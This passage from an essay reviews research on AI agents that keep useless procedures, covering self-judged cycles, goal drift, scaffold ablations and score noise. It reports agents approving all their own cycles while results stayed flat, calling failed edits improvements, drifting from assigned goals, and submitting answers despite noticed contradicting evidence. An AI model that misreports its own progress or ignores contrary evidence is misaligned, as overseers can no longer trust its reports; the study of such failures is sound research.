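| It adopted a procedure to serve that purpose | Doesn't apply | Probably, since checked routes made later walks more reliable |
| It kept the procedure after it stopped helping | Doesn't apply | Yes, from about hour 17 |
| The purpose suffered, and there were signs | Doesn't apply | Yes, since it hardly explored and its checks kept passing |

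The first interpretation is that the agent was filling time. It had no task, and it received a message to continue whenever it stopped, so running the validator was an easy way to comply. The few hundred "No-op" replies in hour 20 support this interpretation, because they look more like the behavior of an agent with nothing to do than of one attached to its audits.

On the second reading, the agent ended up standing in one spot running checks, even though its persona file described it as loving exploration. It seems to have seen the danger, because in hour 14 it said it would look for real problems "rather than inventing busywork". Its vow not to touch objects had already ruled out most of the discoveries other agents made.

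A third candidate for the purpose is the instruction to keep the workspace clean and organised, which the agent followed very thoroughly. If tidiness was the goal, the audits were wasteful but didn't undermine that goal, so the fourth condition fails.

The first reading fits the test better. Telling an agent that it is curious describes its character without assigning it a task, and the persona may not have mattered much. When the researchers ran five more Opus agents without the persona file and with a much shorter system prompt, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. They didn't repeat this with GPT-5.5, so the instruction about tidiness could still explain much of the fifth agent's behaviour. The second agent's unused steps fit the other conditions better, but they have the same weakness as a case of ritualism, because the agent itself chose the goal of climbing the Peak.

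But the run does count against the idea that agents need a score, a supervisor or some kind of career before they will elaborate procedures. This one wrote about 250 kilobytes of checks on its own paperwork with none of these. Testing agents with a real target would show whether such habits take time from the work, and the island would be an easy place to do it. Researchers could give the fifth agent's files to a new GPT-5.5 session, ask it to build as many towers as possible in an hour, and measure how much of the hour it spent on audits. A second session with the same goal and an empty folder would show how much of the auditing came from the files.

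## Whether agents with a real goal mistake activity for progress

The island agents had no task for their paperwork to hold up. An agent with a target is a better test, because anyone can count its results. If it works for weeks and the count doesn't move, there are three likely causes:

- The agent can't see its results, for example because nobody logs the load time.
- It sees them and discounts them, as when it reads 2.6 seconds every night and adds another template.
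- It can't improve them, because no change within its ability would make the page faster.

Only discounting is clear ritualism. An agent that can't see its results has had no sign that anything is wrong. An agent that can't improve them may waste its time, but the purpose loses nothing, since the time would not have helped. (In Merton's account, though, inability is often where ritualism starts.)

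A log of nightly activity looks much the same in all three cases. Showing the agent its results helps to tell them apart, and so does giving the task and files to a fresh copy of the same agent. The copy can outperform the original only if the original had the ability all along.

### Fifty-seven cycles, all approved

The agent that Park and Choi described in July 2026 ran a consumer web service that needed visitors, signups and payments. One part of the agent set the direction and another did the work. The agent judged its own cycles, and a cycle passed if it produced a new way of framing the problem. Over six weeks, the agent evaluated 57 of its 61 cycles and passed all 57. During that time, recorded visitors, signups, payments and search listings stayed flat or at zero.

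The agent noticed the stagnation and carried on. Under its pass rule, a cycle could pass by producing a new analysis, and a report of the stagnation counted as one.

Park and Choi then moved the judging to a separate process that read the service's database, code history, web analytics and a ledger of real results, which nobody could overwrite. Every cycle had to begin with reading the ledger of arrivals and counting the days without growth. Once that count passed a set limit, the evaluator rejected cycles that only added analysis or reworded policies. To pass, a cycle then had to launch something to attract users, improve the product from the viewpoint of outside users, or escalate a yes-or-no decision.

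In the next few cycles, the agent switched from analysis to shipping. Park and Choi don't report how many cycles this lasted or whether any users came. Their evaluator could accept a code change or a live web page as evidence even while the real figures were still at zero. The new rule therefore rewarded shipping, which could in time become another activity that adds nothing to the ledger.

This was one anonymised service, and the pass rule, the judge and the feedback all changed together. Perhaps few people wanted the product, in which case the agent may have been unable to improve the figures.

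### An agent that couldn't tell its good edits from its bad ones

Park and Choi followed this with a small controlled experiment in which an agent edited a website's signup pages to win more signups from simulated users, starting from about 33. They varied only the judge that decided whether to keep each edit, and did three runs of six cycles with each kind of judge.

| Who decided | Useless or harmful edits kept | Helpful edits kept | Best signups | Final signups |
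|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the files | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The signup count | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The percentages in the last row follow from the rule that kept an edit only if signups rose. Those in the first row are also nearly automatic, because the system accepted any edit the agent made and justified. The agent's own assessments are more informative. It called its edit an improvement in all 54 cycles and was wrong in 56% of them. In one run it raised signups from 33 to 104 in three edits, then added testimonials and similar touches that lowered them to 91.

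Here the agent struggled mostly because it couldn't see its results. The stronger model had the same problem, since its mistakes disappeared on a second task where success meant meeting five requirements anyone could check in the files.

Seeing the results didn't improve the agent's ideas, though. When it received the signup figures after every cycle, 56% of its edits failed to help, compared with 50% when it learned only whether the edit had passed. It may not have known how to find more improvements after making the obvious ones. Three runs of one agent are too few to settle this, and the simulated users responded to only four features of the site, with weights the researchers chose.

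### Drifting towards another goal

An agent can also lose sight of its results because it has slipped into pursuing something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this with four models from 2024 in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, a paper from a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. It is the published version of the technical report on agents that pursued profit as a step towards lower emissions.

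Each agent managed a simulated investment fund and had either high profits or low emissions as its assigned goal. No stock served both. In one setting, news stories and emails argued for the other goal without ever ordering the agent to switch. The researchers measured drift as

GD = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if this is negative

φ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its assigned goal, and the baseline is a run without pressure. An agent that puts 80% of its available budget into those stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure scores 0.2.

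All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. After 30 simulated quarters, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from profit. Describing the goal in the prompt as the agent's "one and only goal" removed most of the drift.

The setting with a profit phase was harder. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. Profit phases lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, but after the longest phase, with pressure added, it failed to sell many of the wrong stocks it already held.

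The agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones. Like an old stock, an outdated rule stays in a file unless the agent removes it, so agents could have the same weakness with rules, although nobody tested that here. The agents had fixed prompts and tools and could not rewrite their scaffolds.

The most likely explanation for the drift is that the agents copied their own past behaviour. When Arike and colleagues wiped the conversation at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio alone, longer phases no longer led to more drift. In another test, they replaced the agents' past actions with random text. Agents that had seen more random text did worse, but most of the correlations behind this result were not statistically significant.

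The 2025 models in *Inherited Goal Drift*, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost completely resisted pressure from news and emails. In one setting, however, they took over from a weaker agent that had failed to switch goals, and most still kept the old stocks even though they identified the right goal and invested new money correctly.

The prompt's wording may explain part of this. In a related test, GPT-5-mini drifted until the prompt stated that its budget included stocks it already held. An agent can make the same trades whether it discounts its goal or has misread it.

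### Plans and tests on longer jobs

The most recent evidence on drift is from *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, November 2026), in which four coding agents built browser games from an empty folder. This typically took several hours and about a thousand actions. A language model then reviewed samples of the work from three of the agents and judged that 96% to 100% of the steps still served the game.

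The agents also departed from their plans when they needed to, which an agent attached to its plan would not have done. On the largest games, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's steps that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter of the run. Nearly all of the work outside the plan still served the game, typically by building additions approved after the plan was written. But this kind of review would probably miss ritualism in testing, because a reviewer who sees one sampled unit test will usually agree that it serves the game, even if the agent has already written hundreds of others.

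Kimi K3's testing looks suspicious. It spent 63.5% of its debugging commands on type checks and isolated unit tests, which never display the game. In automated tests of the games' rules, it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, 59.8 against 59.4 out of 100. But people who played the games without knowing which agent had made them preferred Astra's, which had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent, compared with 26% for Kimi K3's.

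Bai and colleagues conclude that the preferred agents tested the running game while Kimi K3 mostly tested its code, but their own figures complicate this. Live browser checks made up 17% of Kimi K3's debugging commands and only 11% of Astra's. The shares for full builds with tests differed much more, at 18% for Kimi K3 and 77% for Astra. Kimi K3 also filled its games with downloaded 3D models, which may have made them look worse, and it ran in a different scaffold from Astra. Its unit tests probably helped it get the rules right, but it couldn't see while it worked whether anyone would enjoy the game.

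*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) reports an experiment on whether the tests agents write make any difference on smaller jobs. It examined 5,000 attempts to fix faults in real software. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and fixed 71.8% of the faults, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and fixed 63.4%.

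That comparison is weak evidence by itself, since the models differ in many other ways. So the researchers also changed the prompts of four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The number of faults fixed changed by at most 13 out of 500, which was never statistically significant, although the amount of computing used changed greatly for three of the models. For these tasks, much of the test writing looks like excess procedure. But the agents did start or stop writing test files when asked, in 37% to 93% of tasks depending on the model. *SWE Atlas* (2026) also reports that better models write fewer and more precise tests, the opposite of what we would expect if test writing were a growing ritual.

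Other agents repeat work because they lose track of what they have done. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct items from software projects. One agent running GPT-5.4 reached the target in 16.7% of tasks, and about two-thirds of its submissions were duplicates. With a controller that tracked its submissions, filtered out duplicates and moved the search along, it reached the target in 77.8% of tasks and submitted no duplicates. Stopping the agent from finishing early was not enough on its own. Because the controller did several things, the improvement can't be credited to better information alone, but an agent that resubmits an item because it has forgotten the first submission is not keeping up a ritual.

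### Agents that see the plateau and carry on

The best record of an agent discounting its results comes from a ten-week project described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026). One agent designed an image-recognition network through about a hundred experiments. It made one change at a time, kept the change if accuracy improved, and otherwise reversed it. It logged every result.

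The first accepted change produced about 80% of the total gain on the first dataset. The agent's progress plateaued after 13 experiments. Only 6 of the next 29 improved the result, by an average of 0.17 percentage points. The agent kept proposing small changes to settings until the researchers gave it access to published papers and explicitly permitted larger changes to the code. The earlier lack of access and explicit permission may therefore partly explain the plateau.

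The agent's behavior at the end of the project is harder to excuse. It found a design that raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% on a large dataset, then tried five narrow variations on it, all of which failed. It correctly concluded in its notes that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but on the next turn it proposed another small variation. When it finally tried a different kind of design, that failed too.

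Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the rule for keeping changes, because a rule that accepts only immediate improvements favours small, safe steps. They also noticed that the agent became cautious after a bold idea failed. They couldn't test either explanation with a single run.

A plateau like this could still mean that the agent has reached the limit of its ability. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check. Its agents worked on open-ended problems for hours or days and could submit solutions for a score as often as they liked. Eight runs of the same agent on the same problem levelled off at scores from 68.3 to 100.0, and more computing didn't close the gap. The agent evidently had the ability to do better in the lower-scoring runs, because it scored higher in other runs.

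The researchers then periodically cleared an agent's conversation but kept its files. Across 11 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55, on a scale adjusted to make the tasks comparable. The agents had apparently been sticking to their first ideas because they could still see their earlier reasoning. Running four copies at a time and continuing with the best one instead raised the average to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Clearing the conversation might help the library's agent less, because it already starts each night without one and gets its habits from its files.

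Agents discount evidence in shorter tasks as well. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), researchers removed the data that supported the correct answers to biology questions. The Claude agents noticed the loss, but still gave the original answers often enough to earn 77% of the credit. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent proposed a molecular structure that implied a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measurement showed three. It noted the mismatch and submitted the structure anyway. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports the same pattern in longer investigations, where agents usually found the evidence that would have decided between rival explanations but often failed to use it. All of these agents held on to a conclusion rather than a procedure, but they show that an agent may not act on results even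 when it sees them.

Some agents do act on the evidence they gather. The system in *AutoRL* (2026) was training a small language model whose accuracy had stalled at 29.74% or below. It kept the existing training method for a while to gather evidence, then made a series of changes, and accuracy reached 41.58%. Other agents stop too early, which is the opposite fault from the library's agent. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), agents tended to accept the first defensible answer and write their report after one shallow pass, until an outside program made them continue.

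### How the cases do on the four-part test

All the agents that worked on extended tasks had a purpose, so they meet the first condition. The table shows whether the main cases meet the other three, and the most likely cause of any lack of progress.

| Case | Did the agent adopt the procedure? | Did it keep it after it stopped helping? | Did the purpose suffer, with signs? | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
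| Web service (Park and Choi) | Partly, since the pass rule favoured analysis | Unknown whether analysis ever helped | Probably | Discounting, which the rule rewarded |
| Signup pages (Park and Choi) | No procedure, only edits | Doesn't apply | Yes, but the agent often couldn't see the signs | Couldn't see results |
| Investment fund (Arike and colleagues) | No, the researchers ordered the profit phase | Yes, in old holdings | Yes | Copying past behaviour |
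| Games (Bai and colleagues) | Yes, in its choice of tests | No evidence that the tests stopped helping | Unclear | Couldn't see whether players enjoyed the game |
| Software faults (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, mostly | Unknown whether the tests ever helped | No measurable harm except cost | None needed |
| Item collection (*Push Your Agent*) | No procedure, only repeated work | Doesn't apply | Yes | Lost count |
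| Network design (Safdar and Saadeldin) | Partly, since people set the rule for keeping changes | Yes, for at least five experiments | Probably | Discounting, perhaps with inability |
| Scored problems (*Fork-and-Flush*) | It adopted ideas, not a procedure | Yes | Yes | Held back by earlier reasoning |

The network designer comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Earlier in the project, five out of seven experiments that made small changes to the current best design succeeded, but the agent kept using this method after it had stopped being useful. There were signs of this in the agent's log and even in its own comments.

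Two doubts remain, because the researchers' rule encouraged the method and nobody knows whether a bolder search would have found anything better. Safdar and Saadeldin could address both by restarting from the 77.91% design with several fresh copies of the agent, half of them free to keep a promising change that lowers accuracy at first. If only those copies got past the plateau, the rule would be the main cause. If copies under the old rule also got past it, the first agent could have gone further and was allowed to, and its attachment to small changes would be much harder to explain without ritualism.

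## Whether scoring results removes useless procedure

The network designer kept a change only when accuracy improved, so a useless step should have been unlikely to enter its design. Researchers can check whether selecting by outcome keeps such steps out by running an ablation, in which they remove one part of a finished scaffold and score the agent again. If the score doesn't drop, the part was probably unnecessary. Ablation results so far differ considerably, mostly because researchers removed different kinds of parts.

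### Which instructions helped

*Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (Nguyen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) splits an agent's instructions into four slots: its role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and control rules about when to retry, change course or stop. Every slot started empty. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, read records of its own attempts and proposed text for a slot, and the search kept whichever version did best on validation tasks. The final test was 134 unseen household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game where an agent might have to clean a cup and put it on a shelf.

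When the search used 32 practice attempts on the control slot alone, success rose from 64.2% to 76.1% (p = 0.0046). The new rules required the agent to avoid repeating an action that had done nothing, open closed containers before taking things out, check that it was holding an object before placing it, and stop once it had reached the goal. Success rose 44 percentage points on tasks that involved examining something under a lamp, but two of the six task types got slightly worse. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the search found no control rule worth keeping, even with twice as many attempts.

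The other three slots gained 3.0, 0.7 and 0.7 points, none of them significant. At this budget the search had kept no text in those slots, so the agents had the same blank instructions as the baseline. Defenders of selection would expect this where no text helps. With about 60 attempts per slot, however, the search kept text in all four. The control slot then gained 5.2 points, which was not significant, and the gains of the other three summed to zero. In this experiment, a longer search left more excess text in the scaffold.

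Other ablations found parts that clearly mattered. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) tested a scaffold revised after its designers diagnosed an agent's failures at simulated science experiments. Without the scaffold's checks on actions, the error they targeted appeared in 30 of 241 tasks instead of none. Without its memory, the error that the memory targeted appeared in 48 tasks instead of 14. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), disabling any of three components lowered the average score from 83.1 to between 73.4 and 79.5. These ablations removed whole components, though, and a component can be valuable even if half its lines do nothing.

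### What equal cost leaves of a team's advantage

An elaborate workflow may also score well just because it uses more computing. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, compared a single agent with a three-role team on the same 134 household tasks. In the team, a planner set a sub-goal every few steps, an executor chose the actions, and a critic commented when the executor got stuck. All three roles used Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers used a search to improve the single agent's prompt, counted the model calls that search made, and gave the team's search about the same number.

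| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, original prompt | 65.7% | 18.7 |
| Single agent, improved prompt | 75.4% | 18.0 |
| Team, after the search | 76.9% | 32.2 |

The team beat the original agent by 11.2 points (p = 0.018), but improving one prompt accounts for 9.7 of those points. Comparing the team only with the original agent would have credited teamwork with that gain. The remaining 1.5 points are two tasks out of 134 (p = 0.80), and the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. In another test, the team had as many practice attempts as the single agent, which allowed the team's search far more calls, and the two tied at 73.9%.

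The search found no useful instructions for the planner or critic and left their prompts empty. It could not remove the roles themselves, because Dylan and colleagues had fixed the team's structure. The planner kept working from its default instructions, intervening 537 times during the test and changing the executor's action 75 times. The critic intervened 163 times and changed 66 actions. These interventions produced no measurable improvement, but keeping the roles isn't ritualism, because the researchers had imposed them.

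### Deleting parts until the agent breaks

In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of four scaffolds that could be removed. They divided each scaffold into 18 to 48 modules, such as a tool or a block of instructions, and switched off one module at a time on a set of development tasks. They kept the modules whose loss clearly hurt performance and removed the rest in stages, starting with those that did least to save computing. They tested each stage on new tasks.

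OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, answered 29.4% of a set of research questions with all 27 modules, 35.0% with only three, and 14.4% with none. Much of the removed material was coding advice, such as how to write pull requests, so the agent predictably could answer questions without it. The improvement may be luck, since the percentages fit 53 and 63 successes in 180 attempts. PaperQA2, which answers questions from scientific papers, did best with nothing removed.

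LIFE-harness is the most relevant of the four because it adapts its scaffold in response to recurring failures, much as the library's agent added a rule after breaking the login page. With all 48 modules off, it did slightly worse on airline customer service and slightly better on retail. Perhaps the model Gao and colleagues used no longer made the mistakes the modules were meant to address.

Scoring only the result can leave a useless step undetected, as one pair of runs shows. A shopping agent instructed to look for cheaper alternatives put the correct five products in its cart, then made 26 more searches and 26 more product lookups without changing anything, until it ran out of steps. Without that instruction, it chose the same products at the same price and stopped, using 74% less text. Both runs scored 100%, so selection based only on the cart would not have favored dropping the instruction.

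Scoring only completed tasks can also make a useful step look useless. In an ablation in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), the agent completed as many tasks without the step that approved its code, but it broke policy more often.

### Procedures that an agent wrote and reused

The best evidence that agents write useful procedures comes from Minecraft, an open-ended building and survival game. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing body of work in which agents create, revise and maintain their own skills. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, which stores an agent's experiences, notes and procedures as ordinary files. The agent decides which procedures to write and when to use them.

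One agent dug a descending staircase by hand, wrote a routine that cut a single step in any direction, and then used it 60 times. After placing two blocks over lava by hand, it wrote a bridge-building routine, which it used again after its character had died and started over. To measure what such routines were worth, the researchers gave agents three new tasks with and without the scripts from an earlier life:

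| New task | Steps without the scripts | Steps with them | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an iron shield | 2,422 | 1,705 | 30% |
| Climb out | 2,010 | 1,867 | 7% |
| Cook meat | 640 | 476 | 26% |

Each figure is an average of five runs, and every run completed its task. The ablation supports the same conclusion. Without agent-written procedures, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 8.7 of the 10 milestones towards mining a diamond instead of 9.7, and 9.0 of 24 towards killing the Ender Dragon instead of 10.7. The ablation is weaker evidence than the new tasks because it had only three runs per condition, and results within a condition typically varied by up to one milestone.

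The agent also switched off an inherited routine after tracing one death in lava to it. The routine had released the key for careful walking. A ritualist would have kept the routine, though a death is an unusually clear sign that something is wrong.

Su and colleagues tested the scripts only as a set, and they don't claim that every script helped. Whether a procedure is a stored routine or a standing rule probably matters more than who wrote it, because an agent that never calls a routine loses almost nothing by keeping it. But the library's agent follows all 41 of its rules every night. The difference shrinks if the scaffold lists every routine in the prompt. OpenHands listed 64 available skills for a task that needed none of them, and removing that list along with two other modules cut the first call's input from 19,706 tokens to 12,953.

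### Putting removal into the selection rule

Most selection loops add parts and wait for a leaner version to turn up by chance. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, a method whose name stands for regularized recursive self-improvement, built pressure to stay small into the loop itself:

- They first ran the unchanged scaffold repeatedly to find out how much its score varies by chance, a margin they write as δ.
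- A candidate has to score at least S* − δ, where S* is the best score so far. This stops the agent from sliding downhill through many small losses.
- If a candidate's score rises by ΔS, and ΔS is larger than δ, its cost may grow by at most β₀ + β₁ΔS. Here β₀ and β₁ are constants that set how much extra cost a gain can justify.
- If recent work on a part has produced no measured gain for a set period, the system tells the model that proposes changes to consider deleting it.

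The number of edits allowed per candidate also falls during the run, so a useless edit has fewer chances to be accepted alongside a useful one.

The researchers improved an agent on legal tasks and then tested it on three other benchmarks of office work:

| Version | Legal tasks used for selection | Average on the other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
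| Selection with no constraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| Without the rules on acceptance | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| Full method | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Selection with no constraints made the agent 2.4 times as expensive. The agent gained 3.4 points on the tasks that decided which changes survived, but only 0.6 on the other benchmarks. Most of what it added was therefore close to useless outside legal work, even though the changes had been selected by scoring results. The score also rose by 2.0 points on legal tasks the search had not used, so some of the additions did help there and weren't just noise.

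The full method did better elsewhere at a much lower cost, but it is unknown how much of that is due to deletion, because Xia and colleagues removed the acceptance rules as a group and don't report how many parts their agent deleted. The deletion rule could also remove a part that guards against a rare disaster, since such a part will go a long time without producing a measured gain.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a gentler technique, SkillEvoReg, which hides random passages of a stored skill while a model revises it. This should keep the revisions from depending on any one passage. The system then restores the hidden text, so the technique doesn't shorten the skill by itself.

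### Old scores can keep a faulty program running

A score can also go out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that check permissions before a protected action. The models had to make the programs do less work while passing every test. A program could save work by remembering an earlier permission and looking it up again only when its version number changed. The researchers then changed the setup so that someone higher up could withdraw permission without changing that number. New tests showed that programs relying on the remembered permission now allowed actions they should have blocked.

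Selecting programs by their stored scores left an unsafe program in control after 100 rounds in 22 of 48 runs, even though the archive contained a correct program in each of those 22. The runs used search components from existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Scoring the archive again fixed this. In a comparison with equal numbers of edits, all 48 runs then had programs that were fully correct on the original tests, though 3 still failed on safety in tests with new combinations of events. In one recorded case, the system replaced the faulty program with a correct one it already had, before the model wrote any new code. In a related experiment with 72 runs, retesting only the programs chosen for further editing left 22 unsafe programs running, whereas retesting the ones chosen to run left none.

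Faults also persisted when the outside world had not changed. Many systems keep the current program if every proposed replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. In each of 14 cases where every replacement failed, this rule left an unsafe program running, and reverting to the original program restored safety. The original also has to pass the current tests, because its earlier pass may no longer be valid.

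The starting point for repairs also mattered. After six rounds, 14 of the same 42 faulty programs were still unsafe when the models edited the faulty version, but only one was when they edited the original. Of the three models, Qwen3 Coder showed the largest gap. A model that starts from a faulty program may keep assumptions it would not have made from scratch, so the library might do better to restart its rule file than to ask the agent to tidy it.

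A system that runs on stored scores comes close, as a whole, to meeting all four conditions for ritualism, because it keeps a procedure that no longer does its job, despite failing tests. But the models had no tendency to keep the faulty programs, and they repaired them promptly when they edited whichever program was running and saw the new test results. The fault was in the selection rule, which Zhang and colleagues had set to rely on old scores. This fault resembles Stanford's unrevisited rules more than Merton's devoted official, and scheduled rescoring removes it.

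### When a step's effect is smaller than the noise

Even an up-to-date score varies by chance. Nguyen and colleagues' baseline with empty instructions solved 64.2% of tasks in one series and 67.2% in another. A third agent, for which the search had also kept no text, solved 65.7%. Scores varied more in Gao and colleagues' retail tests. With one attempt per task, LIFE-harness scored 67.5% with all its modules and 85.0% with none, but the difference was slight with three attempts per task.

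Suppose the library tries out its agent on 200 practice tasks. With the weekly template review the agent would succeed on 70% of such tasks in the long run, and without it on 71%, because the review uses up a little time. The standard error of the difference between two scores is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 200) = 0.046

or 4.6 points, which is more than four times the effect. So if the library scores each version once and adopts the higher scorer, it will drop the review only 57% of the time.

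The library could use a stricter or a more lenient rule. The review lowers the score by one point. For each rule, the table gives the chance of removing the review and the chance of removing a useful step that raises the score by one point. Nine points is about two standard errors.

| The library removes the step if the version without it | Step costs 1 point | Step adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Scores higher | 57% | 39% |
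| Scores at least 9 points higher | 4% | 2% |
| Scores no more than 9 points lower | 99% | 96% |

None of these rules can distinguish the useless step from the useful one. Requiring clear proof of improvement keeps both steps, while allowing small losses removes both, so the outcome depends on the rule's default rather than the evidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the library would need about 33,000 tasks per version. If both versions attempted the same tasks and got different results on only 5% of them, about 4,000 tasks would be enough.

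The problem gets worse as an agent improves. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a short proof that the gains from repeated revision must shrink if quality has a maximum. If quality starts at V₀ and can't exceed 1, and round t adds η(t), then

η(1) + η(2) + η(3) + … ≤ 1 − V₀

An agent that starts with a score of 0.7 out of 1 can gain at most 0.3 in total, so its later improvements must become tiny. By then, a loop that adopts the highest-scoring candidate is choosing mostly by luck, and it will adopt useless steps about as often as useful ones.

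Outcome selection is therefore likely to remove a useless step if the step does noticeable harm, the score is current and includes that harm, and a version without the step is tested. The shopping agent's instruction remained because the score didn't count the extra searches. The planner and critic remained because every candidate included them. A step that uses almost no resources may remain even when the score is current and complete and a version without the step is tested.

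Such steps are easier to detect in groups. If each of ten steps lowers the success rate of the library's agent by one percentage point and their effects add up, a version without any of them would succeed on 80% of tasks instead of 70%, and would outscore the original in about 99% of comparisons. The library could also penalize time, which it can measure much more precisely than it can measure success with 200 tasks. It could then delete any group of steps whose removal saves time without clearly lowering the success rate.

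That rule would be reckless for steps that guard against rare failures. For these, the library could count the specific error that the step should prevent. *Trace-to-Architecture* did this and found that removing the checks raised the number of tasks with the error from 0 to 30. If the error is too rare to wait for, the library can cause it on purpose in a test copy, by breaking the login page and seeing whether the agent's tests detect the fault and whether any reader would have been locked out. Before the ninth night, the tests would detect the fault and readers would have been locked out. Afterwards, the tests would still detect it, but no reader would be locked out because none uses that page any more.
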